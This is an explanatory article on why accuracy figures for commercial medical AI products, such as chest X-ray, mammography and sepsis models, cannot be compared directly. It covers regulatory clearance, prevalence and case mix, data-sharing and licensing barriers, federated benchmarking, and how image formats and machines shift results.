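# Comparing medical AI products fairly: access to data, input formats and independent benchmarks

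## Why published accuracy figures cannot be compared directly

A medical AI product is an AI system that a company sells or offers for use in patient care, as distinct from a research model. Most such products read images. Radiology accounts for 78% of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025 (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). An image reader for chest X-rays typically gives a probability score for each kind of abnormality and draws boxes around the suspicious areas (*Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms*).

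Risk predictors work from the patient's record instead. More than half of US hospitals deployed the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, the body's life-threatening response to an infection. In an evaluation that Abulibdeh and colleagues cite, it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis but raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Language-model assistants, the newest kind, write text. The Australian company Harrison.ai announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that its software for drafting radiology reports had received this designation, which speeds up review but is not permission to sell. In August, the FDA (2026) was still asking for opinions on how to regulate generative products.

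Several products are often on sale for the same task, each with its own accuracy figures. Hospitals cannot reliably choose between them by taking the highest figure, because the figures are based on different patients and different rules for what counts as a correct answer. Those differences alone can change a figure by tens of percentage points.

### Thirteen products for one task

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on drugs and devices. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023) covers software that hospitals could buy to pick out possible lung cancers on chest X-rays requested by family doctors. The *Recommendations* section lists thirteen products, from companies including Siemens Healthineers, Samsung, Lunit and Qure.ai, and NICE concluded that all of them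 need more research.

NICE's *Committee discussion* gives the reasons. The committee considered fourteen products, including red dot from Behold.ai, which is absent from the list of recommendations. It had no evidence for ten of them. Studies existed for the other four, but each tested a single product, so the committee could not compare them. Clinical experts told the committee that junior doctors must reach a minimum standard before they may report chest X-rays and that software needs a similar benchmark, but none existed.

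AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI* reported that the Dutch-led Project AIR grew out of the observation that clinical centres rarely have the staff and resources to compare several products before they buy. The project tests radiology products on common sets of images. Buyers who can't make their own comparisons have to rely on regulatory approval and whatever accuracy figures have been published.

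### What a CE mark and an FDA clearance establish

A CE mark allows a company to sell its product in the European Union. The Medical Device Regulation requires the company to supply clinical evidence and to keep monitoring the product afterwards, but *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) points out that this material is not public.

Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) procedure. It requires a finding that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. On 5 September 2026, the consultancy IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list, 96.2% of them with a 510(k) number.

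The FDA describes its check as a focused review of safety and effectiveness, which includes whether the company's study suited the intended use. It also warns that the public summaries leave out most of what a company may submit. A 510(k) review compares the new device with an older one, called the predicate, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older device. Abulibdeh and colleagues object that gaps in evidence can pass down such a chain. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 authorised devices to a registered trial, and only three to a trial of outcomes such as death or readmission. In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, Cajas Ordóñez said that due diligence only begins with clearance.

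For a buyer with thirteen candidates, the more important limit is that nobody ranks them. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a November 2026 review of software that measures plaque in the heart's arteries, notes that clearance certifies a device's equivalence to a predicate but does not establish whether two current devices would give comparable results. The CE mark is no better a guide to relative accuracy. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) reports that the share of visible lung cancers found by seven CE-marked chest X-ray products ranged from 20.8% to 77.8% in one group of patients in Sheffield.

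### The basic measures

Most published figures describe stand-alone performance, which is how accurate a product's output is without a clinician using it. This differs from practice, since none of the chest X-ray products that NICE assessed had approval to make a diagnosis by itself.

Every such figure depends on a reference standard, the method that decides what the correct answer is for each patient. For lung cancer this could be a biopsy, a CT scan or the agreed opinion of several radiologists. Once the correct answers are fixed, each patient is a true positive (has the condition, and the product flags it), a false negative (has it, no flag), a false positive (does not have it, flag) or a true negative (does not have it, no flag). Three measures follow from the counts:

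Sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

Specificity = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives)

Positive predictive value = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the product flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, which is what a doctor looking at a flag wants to know.

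The reference standard can affect a reported accuracy figure more than the choice of product does. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* paired 1,707 chest X-rays with CT scans of the same patients. CT confirmed 3,573 abnormalities, but radiologists could see only 1,981 of them (55.4%) on the X-rays. The study counted only these visible abnormalities when it calculated sensitivity. A product that found all of them and no others would therefore have a sensitivity of 100%, but the same output would score 55.4% if every abnormality on CT counted.

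Whether a product flags a patient also depends on its threshold, the score above which a result counts as positive. Lowering the threshold catches more patients who have the condition but raises more false alarms, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. A sensitivity figure is nearly worthless without the specificity, because a product that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100%. A hospital can't solve this by setting the same threshold for every product, because their raw scores may be on different scales. They were in Project AIR, where a score of 60 from one product did not necessarily mean the same as a 60 from another.

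The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly. However, the AUC does not show how a product performs at the threshold used in practice. Two products with the same AUC can flag very different numbers of patients for a scan at the thresholds their makers have set.

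Some published figures use different metrics for different tasks. *Artificial intelligence for the detection and classification of occupational pneumoconioses*, a review of AI for lung diseases caused by dust, found AUCs for detecting disease and accuracies for staging it, and cautions against treating the two as equivalent.

### How the patients change the figures

Positive predictive value shifts with prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition. The relation is exact:

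Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Consider an imaginary product with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and three real levels of prevalence. In the Project AIR test set 144 of 386 patients, about 37%, had a lung nodule, according to Diagnostic Imaging. In the Sheffield comparison 1.4% of the patients had a lung cancer that was visible on the X-ray. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, a British trial with 93,326 X-rays requested in primary care, doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 0.6%. (A nodule, a visible tumour and a diagnosed cancer are three different conditions, but for the arithmetic only the percentages count.)

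| Prevalence | With the condition, per 10,000 patients | Correct flags | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.3% | 3,730 | 2,984 | 627 | 83% |
| 1.4% | 140 | 112 | 986 | 10% |
| 0.6% | 60 | 48 | 994 | 5% |

The software is identical in all three rows. If a hospital sent every flagged patient straight for a CT scan, it would scan about ten people for each true case at a prevalence of 1.4%, and about twenty-two at 0.6%. A company that tested its product on a group in which a third of the patients had nodules could truthfully advertise 83%.

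A buyer can correct for this effect by putting the local prevalence into the formula. The corrected figures still cannot be compared directly, because sensitivity and specificity themselves depend on how hard the cases are.

Suppose a product finds 95% of large, obvious tumours and 50% of small or half-hidden ones. Its sensitivity is 86% in a test where 80% of the tumours are obvious, but 63.5% where only 30% are. Specificity also depends on the mix of patients. If the product wrongly flags 5% of people with clear lungs and 30% of people with old scars or other lung disease, its specificity is about 94% when 5% of the patients without cancer have such scars or disease, and 82.5% when half of them do. A hospital can correct for these differences only if the company publishes its results by type of case and the hospital knows its own mix of cases.

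The numbers in that example are invented, but the effect is real. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* tested three AI models on X-rays from health screening and found that detection fell as lesions became harder to see. NICE had the same concern about the chest X-ray studies it reviewed. Hospital inpatients and emergency patients may have more advanced, easier-to-spot disease than people whose family doctor wants to rule out cancer. Some studies also excluded poor-quality images or nodules below a certain size.

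Two honest accuracy figures for the same product can differ widely. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that Annalise Enterprise CXR, one of the thirteen products on the NICE list, reached a sensitivity of 95.87% and an estimated specificity of 79.11% in Greater Manchester. The Sheffield comparison, which had 72 cancer patients, included version 3.8 of the same product, and no product there had a sensitivity above 77.8%. Annalise's sensitivity was therefore at least 18 percentage points lower in Sheffield, although all the cancer patients in both studies had visible abnormalities on their X-rays.

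Both figures may be correct. The Manchester team chose which of the product's 124 findings should count as suspicious, partly based on how often each appeared in its cancer patients and in ordinary referrals. Counting more findings as suspicious catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. The tumours may also have been easier to see, or the software may have changed. A buyer cannot tell from the two percentages alone which explanation is right, and a rival's 90% from a third hospital would be just as hard to interpret.

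### How much evidence exists, and who produced it

These difficulties would matter less if each product had been tested in many studies, covering many kinds of patients. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) found that 64 of 100 CE-marked radiology products had no peer-reviewed evidence in 2020. Antonissen and colleagues repeated the exercise for the 173 products on the market in March 2023, and found that the share with at least one peer-reviewed paper had risen from 36% to 66%. Among the 85 products included in both counts, it had risen from 39% to 81%.

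This is an improvement, but one paper is a low standard, and 39% of the 173 products had between one and three. Stand-alone diagnostic accuracy was still the most common subject, in 57% of the newer papers. About 24% studied effects beyond accuracy, such as whether the product helped radiologists perform better or improved patient outcomes.

The share of papers independent of the vendor did not grow. Antonissen and colleagues judged independence by authors, funding and declared interests. They classed 116 of 237 papers (49%) as vendor-independent in the 2020 analysis and 188 of 421 (45%) in the later one, a drop small enough to be chance. More than half of the newer papers had some tie to the company whose product they assessed. The review found only 36 papers that dealt with more than one product, and some of those may not have compared the products.

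The count is now more than three years old. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, a May 2026 review from the same group, extended the search to January 2025, but only for products that analyze CT scans for lung nodules. The market has since grown to more than 300 radiology products, according to AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection*, so the current figure may be higher or lower than 66%.

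### What a fair comparison requires

A head-to-head comparison tests several products on the same patients and scores them by the same rules. Using the same patients removes the largest distortions, because prevalence and the mix of easy and hard cases are then the same for every product. But the ranking may not hold at a hospital with a different patient population.

Each product must also receive the kind of input its maker designed it for. A product built for full-quality original files may do badly on compressed copies, and the result would then reflect the test more than the software.

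The scoring rules have to specify the reference standard, the threshold and how to count unprocessed cases, meaning patients for whom a product returns no usable result. None of the studies NICE considered reported how many images the software had rejected. If these patients are left out of the count, a product that rejects every blurred X-ray will look better than one that analyses them all.

Results need version numbers because companies update their software, and an old figure may describe a product that no longer exists. Even the Sheffield researchers could name a version for only six of the seven products in their study, and had to list the seventh, Rayscape CXR, under "multiple versions".

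Finally, the comparison should be independent, meaning that the people who run it have no financial interest in any of the products tested. This matters because they choose the patients and the threshold, and decide whether to publish unwelcome results.

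## Who controls the patient data and the software

A head-to-head comparison requires running several companies' software on the same patients' records. Hospitals hold the records, which they can't share freely, and the companies that control the software rarely disclose what they trained it on. An independent tester usually owns neither, so a hospital or a company can prevent a comparison by declining to take part.

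### Why hospitals hold back patient data

Hospitals that share records risk liability for theft or misuse, breaches of privacy law and the loss of public trust, according to Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*. These laws include HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in the European Union. Hospitals that do share records typically sign a data agreement with the recipient, which often takes several months or more. Removing patients' names does not remove the need for paperwork. Jungmann, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Commercial AI solutions in detecting COVID-19 pneumonia in chest CT*, used fully anonymised scans but still needed approval from two ethics committees and a signed agreement with every company.

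The hospital also has little to gain. Karargyris and colleagues point out that it may bear more of the risk than the developer and receive a much smaller share of any profit.

Somebody must then establish the correct answer for each patient. Specialists' time is expensive, so testers often use answers that already exist or that a computer can derive. The COVID-19 study used laboratory tests for the virus as its reference standard. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) identified sepsis automatically from test results and treatment orders in 227,091 hospital visits. They acknowledge that such labels agree imperfectly with doctors' manual review of each record, which is the better method, but nobody could review that many records by hand.

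### What companies keep to themselves

A product may do well on a test because its developer trained it on some of the same patients. To rule this out, a tester needs to know which patients were in the training data, and companies seldom disclose this. Jungmann and colleagues had no information on the training data of any of the four systems they tested. Some companies tell their customers more than the public. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, note that full details of how Epic developed its current sepsis model are available to Epic's customers.

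A hospital can partly solve the problem without the companies' lists by testing on records it has never released to any developer.

Some products also run only on their makers' servers. *Artificial intelligence for health evaluation considerations* (2023), from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, warns that companies cannot always submit commercial products for testing, partly because the software is hard to package in a container. A container is a bundle that holds a program and everything it needs to run on another computer. If a company can't or won't supply one, the hospital must send the company its patient data, and so still has to negotiate a data agreement.

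### What the licences permit

The licence for a product may not allow a hospital that has bought it to run its own comparison, even though the hospital has both the software and the patients.

DeepHealth sells software for breast, lung, prostate and brain imaging. DeepHealth's *End User License Agreement* (2026) forbids customers to use the software for "competitive analysis", which it does not define, or for "any other purpose that is to the Licensor's commercial disadvantage". A published ranking with DeepHealth near the bottom would seem to fit the second description. Customers may not give other people access to the software, even their own contractors. A DeepHealth employee must also review any research results before the customer presents or publishes them. The agreement requires only a review, not approval, but it sets no deadline, so a slow review could delay a paper.

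Lunit's *Vendor Master License and Services Agreement* (2026), the American contract of one of the companies on NICE's list, is less restrictive. Its list of prohibited uses mentions neither benchmarking nor publication. However, the agreement limits customers to "internal business purposes" and forbids them to make the product available to third parties or use it to promote a competing one. A hospital's own staff could probably compare Lunit's product with a rival before renewing a contract, but an outside university team would need Lunit's permission. If a customer breaks these rules, Lunit can end the contract immediately, without allowing the usual thirty days to fix the breach.

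Two contracts do not show how common such terms are, and a large hospital may be able to negotiate exceptions before it signs.

Both contracts also make it harder to keep test patients out of the training data. Lunit receives a perpetual right to improve its software with de-identified data from its customers, and DeepHealth may train models on such data. If a hospital already uses one of these products and compares it with rivals on past patients, the installed product may have been trained on data from some of those patients, while the rivals would not have been. The hospital can avoid this by using only patients examined after the company finished training the current version, provided the company discloses that date.

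### Sending the data to the company

The simplest arrangement for a company is to receive the test cases and run its own software on them. The hospital anonymises the records, signs an agreement with each company and uploads the files. The company sends back the outputs, and the tester compares them with correct answers that the company has not seen.

When the company receives the patient records and runs the software itself, its trade secrets are at little risk. The hospital must trust the company to delete the records afterwards. The tester must trust that the results come from the stated version, and that no employee looked at the difficult cases and corrected the software's answers.

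Between June 2020 and February 2021, Jungmann and colleagues offered nine companies a free test of their software for detecting COVID-19 on chest CT scans. Five did not take part, because they had no suitable product ready or could not agree on the terms of the data transfer. The paper does not give a count for each reason. The other four supplied contextflow DEMO Lung CT 1.1.8, icometrix Icolung 0.6.0, Infervision InferRead CT Pneumonia 1 and Siemens Pneumonia Assessment 2.0. All four products were still in development and not yet for sale.

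The test set held 500 scans from hospitals in Mainz and Cologne. Fifty came from patients with laboratory-confirmed COVID-19. The other 450 were taken in 2018, before the virus existed in humans. Each company downloaded the scans without knowing how many showed COVID-19, and returned a spreadsheet marking each scan as suspicious or not. Two radiologists read the same scans, also without clinical information.

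| Reader | Scans analysed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 497 | 96% | 62% | 21% |
| Company 2 | 174 | 77% | 31% | 24% |
| Company 3 | 498 | 62% | 80% | 25% |
| Company 4 | 498 | 85% | 60% | 19% |
| Radiologist 1 | 498 | 92% | 88% | 44% |
| Radiologist 2 | 498 | 79% | 92% | 50% |

Both radiologists had a higher specificity than all four systems, and only Company 1 had a higher sensitivity than the better radiologist. But a hospital could not have used the table to choose a product. The researchers named the four systems and reported that one of them found 96% of the cases, but they had no agreement that allowed them to name the companies beside their results.

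The second row also shows how easily products given the same test set can end up being tested on different scans. Company 2's software accepted only scans made without contrast dye. Of the scans it analysed, 22% came from COVID-19 patients, against about 10% for the others, so its positive predictive value of 24% is barely better than flagging patients at random, even though it looks competitive in the table.

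Once a company has the test cases, the tester can't safely use them again. The company could keep the images, pay people to label them and train on them before the next round. ITU considers a variant in which a testing platform sends cases to the company's server over the internet, and concludes that every round would need new cases. The platform would also have to test all competitors at the same time. Otherwise, a developer could enter one model to collect the cases and later enter a second one that benefits from them.

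*MedBench v4* (2025), a benchmark for Chinese medical language models, is designed to limit this kind of cheating. It gives each model a random selection of questions, restricts how often developers can submit and never releases the correct answers. These measures slow cheating, but developers still receive the questions.

### Sending the software to the data

A hospital can keep its patient records on its own systems if the company sends its software to the hospital. The company packages the product as a software container, and the hospital installs it on a secure computer with no internet connection. After a trial run on sample cases confirms that the product works as it does at the company, the hospital's researchers run it on the test set and compare its outputs with the correct answers.

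The company must now trust the hospital not to copy the product. ITU warns that even without the source code, somebody could feed in many images, record the answers and train an imitation on them. Patient records are safer, because software without a connection cannot easily send them out. But installation can be slow. *Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images* (Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues, 2024) describes a London eye-screening study in which several companies struggled to make cloud-based software run offline. It took between 96 and 460 days to get from the invitation to a working installation.

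No installation is necessary if the hospital already uses the product. Outsiders tested the Epic Sepsis Model this way. Epic Systems released the model in 2018, and it is built into the company's patient-record software. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test on 27,697 patients in 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, according to the summary in *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*.

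Epic disputed the study of its sepsis model, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The disagreement was largely about the reference standard. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to patients. Results from other hospitals did not settle the dispute, since external tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

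Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it at four US health systems with data from August 2023 to March 2025. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while the first version, which kept running unseen in the background, reached 0.65 to 0.84. The new version was better at every site. (Epic's own figures for it, 0.83 to 0.86, reached the researchers in a video call.)

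Most alerts are still false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The Way the 60% was calculated also favors the model. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. That removed 30% of the sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% there.

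In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

Testing a product that is already in use can make it look more accurate than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that the researchers used, so the alert itself can help cause a patient to be counted as having sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely. Dutta and colleagues hid the scores from doctors during their test at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, which avoided the problem.

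### Sending both to a third party

The hospital and the companies can also hand the data and the software to an organisation that both sides trust to operate the test. In the process ITU describes, hospitals supply the test cases and their correct answers, and developers upload finished models. The operator runs the models on a closed system without internet access, scores the outputs by rules that experts have set in advance, and sends the results to the developers and the organisers.

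Having an operator between the hospitals and the companies reduces the number of contracts. If three hospitals wanted to test ten products by sending data to the companies, they could need thirty agreements. With an operator, thirteen would be enough. The operator can also repeat the test on the same secret cases whenever a company updates its product.

Hospitals and companies all depend on the operator, because a leak would expose every hospital's patients and every company's software at once. Even without a leak, the hidden test cases can become a less reliable measure. If developers may submit as often as they like and see a score each time, they can keep the changes that happen to raise it and gradually fit their models to cases they have never seen. Limiting the number of submissions helps. The operator also cannot test products that must stay on their makers' servers.

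### Sending the software round several hospitals

A test at one hospital may say little about the next, but pooling records from many hospitals multiplies the legal work. Federated evaluation avoids the pooling. The software travels to each hospital, and only the results come back. The best-known platform for this is MedPerf, which the engineering consortium MLCommons runs as an open-source project. Karargyris and colleagues describe the procedure:

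1. A committee, which may include doctors, patients' groups and regulators, defines the task, the patients, the labelling method and the scoring. It supplies programs that prepare the data and calculate the scores.
2. Each hospital prepares and labels its own records and checks that they fit the format.
3. Developers submit their models in containers, and the committee approves them.
4. Each hospital downloads the models, runs them on its own computers and calculates the scores.
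5. The hospital looks at the scores and decides whether to send them to the central server, which never receives patient records.

In a 2022 competition to outline brain tumours on scans, the platform ran 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. By August 2024, 51 institutions had joined a follow-up study on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, according to MLCommons. In a later part of that work, seven sites in North America and Europe tested a model on 1,568 brain scans through a new browser interface designed for people without technical training. The results also show why models need to be tested at several sites. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that one model was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% at another.

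However, these were tests of research models. Neither Karargyris and colleagues nor MLCommons describes a comparison of products on sale, whose makers have more to lose if a model leaks. A company would have to trust every participating hospital with its software, and the 2023 version of MedPerf largely left owners to protect their own models.

The organisers have to trust records they cannot see. A hospital may label its cases carelessly or withhold an embarrassing score. ITU raises the possibility of sabotage, in which a hospital with its own product adds invisible noise to the images to make competing products fail. Hospitals also store their data differently. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) notes that MedPerf has no complete system for translating between formats, so each benchmark needs its own program to prepare the data.

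New hardware may make companies less reluctant. In August 2026, Google Cloud and MLCommons launched a version of MedPerf that runs inside sealed areas of a processor. The system releases patient data only after a cryptographic check confirms that the approved program is running. According to Mitchell, the hospitals, the other participants and Google cannot see the data or the model's code during the test. The hospital must still agree to put its records in a commercial cloud, and both sides must trust the hardware.

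Google DeepMind (2026) let outside evaluators test a Gemini model in a similar environment that same month. The evaluators could not see the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and the company could not see their questions or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Gemini is a general-purpose model, but developers of medical products have the same commercial worry about leaked weights.

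### Should the test cases stay secret?

ITU insists that developers must not see the test data in advance. A model that has memorised the cases can score very well and then fail on new patients. Keeping the data secret is the surest protection against this, especially when developers can make money from a good score.

But keeping the test cases secret also prevents outsiders from checking the correct answers. Dutta and colleagues scored the second Epic model on 198,494 hospital visits in 2024, using three established definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85 under the definition for public health surveillance, 0.89 under the one most common in research and 0.94 under the one for hospital quality reports. The patients and the model's scores were identical each time. If an organiser kept the definition secret along with the cases, outsiders could not tell whether a product with an AUC of 0.94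 was better than one with 0.85.

Organisers don't have to keep their definition of a correct answer secret. A developer gains little unfair advantage from knowing how they decide who has sepsis, or how many radiologists must agree on a tumour. ITU recommends that organisers publish a benchmark's design and submit it to peer review, which they can do without revealing any cases.

Publishing the rules doesn't show whether they were applied correctly. A radiologist may have overlooked a tumour that the software found, in which case the product's correct finding would be scored as an error. Independent specialists could re-read a random sample of the cases under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rate. They should also re-read cases in which several products agree with each other but not with the official answer, because mistakes are most likely there. This takes more specialist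 time, but far less than labelling a new test set after the old one has leaked.

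## How differing input formats distort a comparison

A tester who has obtained the patient records and the software can still distort a comparison by giving the software unsuitable files. Every product requires certain file types, resolutions, views or data fields, and a language model also requires a certain prompt format.

### From the X-ray machine to the product

Mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, go through several changes before they reach any AI product. The machine first corrects the signal for faulty detector elements, which gives a raw or "for processing" image. That image has far more levels of contrast than the eye can distinguish, so the machine's software narrows the range. It also sharpens the picture and reduces noise. Radiologists read the result, the "for presentation" image. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (2026) notes that every manufacturer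 has its own proprietary software for this step, with settings that differ between sites and change over time.

AI companies mostly design their products for processed mammograms, because hospitals rarely keep the raw ones. *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* (2025) reports that Britain's NHS breast screening programme does not routinely store raw images because of the cost. Testers could therefore hardly use the programme's past patients to evaluate a product that needs raw images.

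Processed images vary widely even within one country. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) covers the settings of 498 British mammography systems from January 2023 to February 2024. The systems included seven models, each with two to seven versions of the workstation software and three to ten versions or settings of image processing. Only a third of the Siemens machines used the standard X-ray dose, and the others ranged from 80% to 150% of it. The audit did not run any AI on the images, so it cannot show how much these differences affect AI results.

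In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial product on mammograms from a British regional screening programme. After a software upgrade on the mammography machines, the share of women whom the product would have recalled for further tests roughly tripled. According to Mackenzie and colleagues, the upgrade changed the sharpness of the images so slightly that people could hardly see it. If a tester had set one product's threshold before the upgrade and a rival's afterwards, the first product would have looked far worse, although neither product had changed.

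More changes happen when somebody exports the image. Hospitals store most medical images as DICOM files, which contain the image and a header with the patient's details, the machine's settings and the image's dimensions. Converting the file to JPEG or PNG, the formats of ordinary digital pictures, loses the header information, as *Automatic classification of medical image modality and anatomical location* (2021) explains. JPEG compression also discards some detail to save space.

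Conversion can also reduce the number of grey levels. An image with 8 bits per pixel can have 256 shades of grey, while one with 16 bits can have 65,536. *Artificial Intelligence Pipeline for Mammography-Based Breast Cancer Detection* (2025) reports that converting mammograms from DICOM to 8-bit PNG made a research model less accurate. Converting to 16-bit PNG restored its performance, which shows that the lost grey levels caused the drop, rather than the change of file type.

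Radiologists see features that would otherwise be too faint for the eye by windowing, which means stretching a narrow band of brightness over the full range from black to white. Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023), in *WindowNet*, built this step into a research model for chest X-rays. Its average AUC was 0.812, against 0.759 for a common design without windowing. This gap of 0.05 came from how the model handled brightness, and a gap that size could easily reorder a ranking of products.

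A DICOM file's header often, but not always, contains the machine's recommended window settings. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (2022) tested an open-source chest X-ray model, for which the researchers had to convert DICOM files to PNG. They used the header's window settings where these existed, and otherwise the full range from the darkest to the brightest pixel. Images in the same test were therefore converted differently, depending on whether their headers included window settings. Mackenzie and colleagues found that each manufacturer records its image processing in a different header field, often as a string of letters and numbers without a key. They also found that some headers were incomplete, and warn that even complete ones can contain errors.

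Products also differ in which examinations they accept. Version 1.2 of Google's mammography system needs the four standard views, two of each breast. It excludes women with breast implants, images below 3,000 × 2,000 pixels, and examinations with missing or additional views, according to the Google-led study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). Some companies in the London eye-screening study required images larger than 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, but some of the photographs were smaller.

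### The same product on different machines

A hospital usually cannot choose its X-ray machines to suit its software, so it needs to know how a product performs on the equipment it already owns. A company's licence for that equipment is weak evidence of how well the product performs on it.

*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested iCAD's ProFound AI 3.1 on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The product gives each examination a score from 0 to 100. The researchers first used a threshold of 23, which worked best for all the mammograms together, and then the best threshold for each machine.

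| Machine | Sensitivity at 23 | Specificity at 23 | Best threshold for the machine | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Mammomat Inspiration | 90.5% | 76.9% | 37 | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| GE Senographe Pristina | 90.5% | 77.6% | 30 | 90.5% | 83.1% |
| Philips MicroDose L50 | 65.7% | 95.4% | 16 | 77.1% | 92.0% |

With the shared threshold, the product missed about a third of the cancers on the Philips machines and a tenth on the others. A lower threshold for Philips detected some of the missed cancers, but sensitivity was still more than ten percentage points lower than on the other two. These figures probably overstate accuracy a little, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same patients they used to measure it. The Philips group also had only 35 cancers, so the sensitivity estimate for that group is uncertain.

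The company had licensed the product for all three machines. One of its executives told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic equipment. Blum and colleagues suspect the cause was too few Philips images in the training data, though they can't rule out differences in image quality. The images were at least good enough for radiologists, who had found 33 of the 35 cancers.

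Sometimes a change of machine shifts the scores without making the product worse at distinguishing patients with the disease from those without it. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* (2023) compared one breast product on machines from two manufacturers. At the same threshold, its sensitivity was 90.1% on one make and 81.8% on the other, but the AUCs were 0.93 and 0.92. Setting a separate threshold for each make can largely correct this kind of shift, but on the Philips machines the product remained less accurate even after the adjustment.

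Equipment can also change which product performs best. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* (Codlin, Dao and colleagues, 2021) tested twelve products on chest X-rays of 1,032 people in Ho Chi Minh City, with a laboratory test of sputum as the reference standard. The X-rays came from two machines, made by JPI Healthcare and DRTECH. The makers of the seven best products all stated that their software worked with any X-ray machine.

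| Product | AUC, JPI Healthcare | AUC, DRTECH |
|---|---|---|
| Qure.ai qXR v3 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Delft Imaging CAD4TB v7 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| DeepTek Genki v2 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Lunit INSIGHT CXR v3.1.0.0 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Infervision InferRead DR Chest v1.0.0.0 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Oxipit ChestEye v1 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| JF Healthcare JF CXR-1 v3.0 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Lunit's product ranks fourth on the JPI machine and first on the DRTECH machine. But the differences between machines were statistically significant only for Oxipit and DeepTek, and the JPI results include only 29 people with tuberculosis, so the exact order is unreliable.

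The people X-rayed on the two machines also differed. Of the 539 people X-rayed on the DRTECH machine, 104 had tuberculosis, compared with 29 of 493 on the other, and the DRTECH group may have been harder to diagnose. But a harder group would tend to lower every product's AUC, and the AUCs of Lunit and JF Healthcare hardly changed, so the machine probably helps explain why some products did worse. Codlin and colleagues left out seven X-rays from five rarer machines, so the test could not show how well the products work with more unusual equipment.

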